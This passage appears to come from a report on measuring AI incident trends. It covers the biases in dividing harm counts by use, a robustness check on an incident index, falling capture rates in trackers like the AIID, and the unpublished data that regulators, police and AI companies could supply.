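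Dividing by use can also mislead for two of the series, copyright suits and banned accounts. A developer may copy a library of books once, and the resulting lawsuits don't multiply when its chatbot answers more questions, so the number of suits per use falls almost automatically as use grows. The number of banned accounts depends on how hard a company looks for misuse, so better detection would make the system appear more dangerous.

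To test the result, Trout and colleagues recalculated it without each series in turn and then without each pair. Incidents per unit of use clearly fell in 44 of the 45 versions. When they removed one series at a time, the 2025 value ranged from 11.2 to 30.9 per cent of the starting level. When they removed both the AIID and the lawsuits, the incident index rose to 145.8 times its starting level, which they attribute partly to the missing company data for 2023. The finding therefore depends on keeping at least one of these two series, which rely on reporters or plaintiffs.

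AIID incidents roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled, while spending on access to models grew about 25-fold over the same period. Volunteers, journalists and lawyers can't expand their work 25-fold in two years, so the capture rate may have fallen as use grew. If it fell to a fifth of its earlier level, the index would look the same even if the technology had not become any safer. Real improvement is plausible in at least one field, since crash filings per mile for self-driving vehicles fell by about 40 per cent in a single year.

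### Corrections that need unpublished data

Most of these corrections fail for lack of a particular number. The table lists the missing data and who could supply it.

| Correction | Missing data | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of capture rates | The share of people harmed by an AI system's answers whose cases reach any public record | Surveys that ask users about harm as well as use |
| Capture-recapture | The overlap between a tracker and a list that does not depend on the press | Regulators and police forces that could match their files to incidents |
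| Harm per exposure for chatbots | The rate of bad replies in ordinary use, and how often they contribute to an injury | AI companies for the replies, hospitals and coroners for the injuries |
| Harm per exposure for fraud and hacking | The number of attempts, including those that failed | Platforms, banks and telephone companies |
| Harm per exposure for facial recognition | The number of searches by state and local police | Police forces |

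Mengesha and colleagues note that financial firms report security breaches directly to government authorities, so those authorities may have enough data to classify the trend in AI-enabled attacks. They also recommend surveys and data from AI companies for harms that are too private to report, such as mishandled conversations about self-harm, and for harms common enough for a population survey to detect, such as sexual deepfakes.

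European law may produce some of the missing exposure data. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the accompanying code of practice sets similar duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. But neither document specifies how to analyse the data, so two companies could meet these requirements with figures that aren't comparable.
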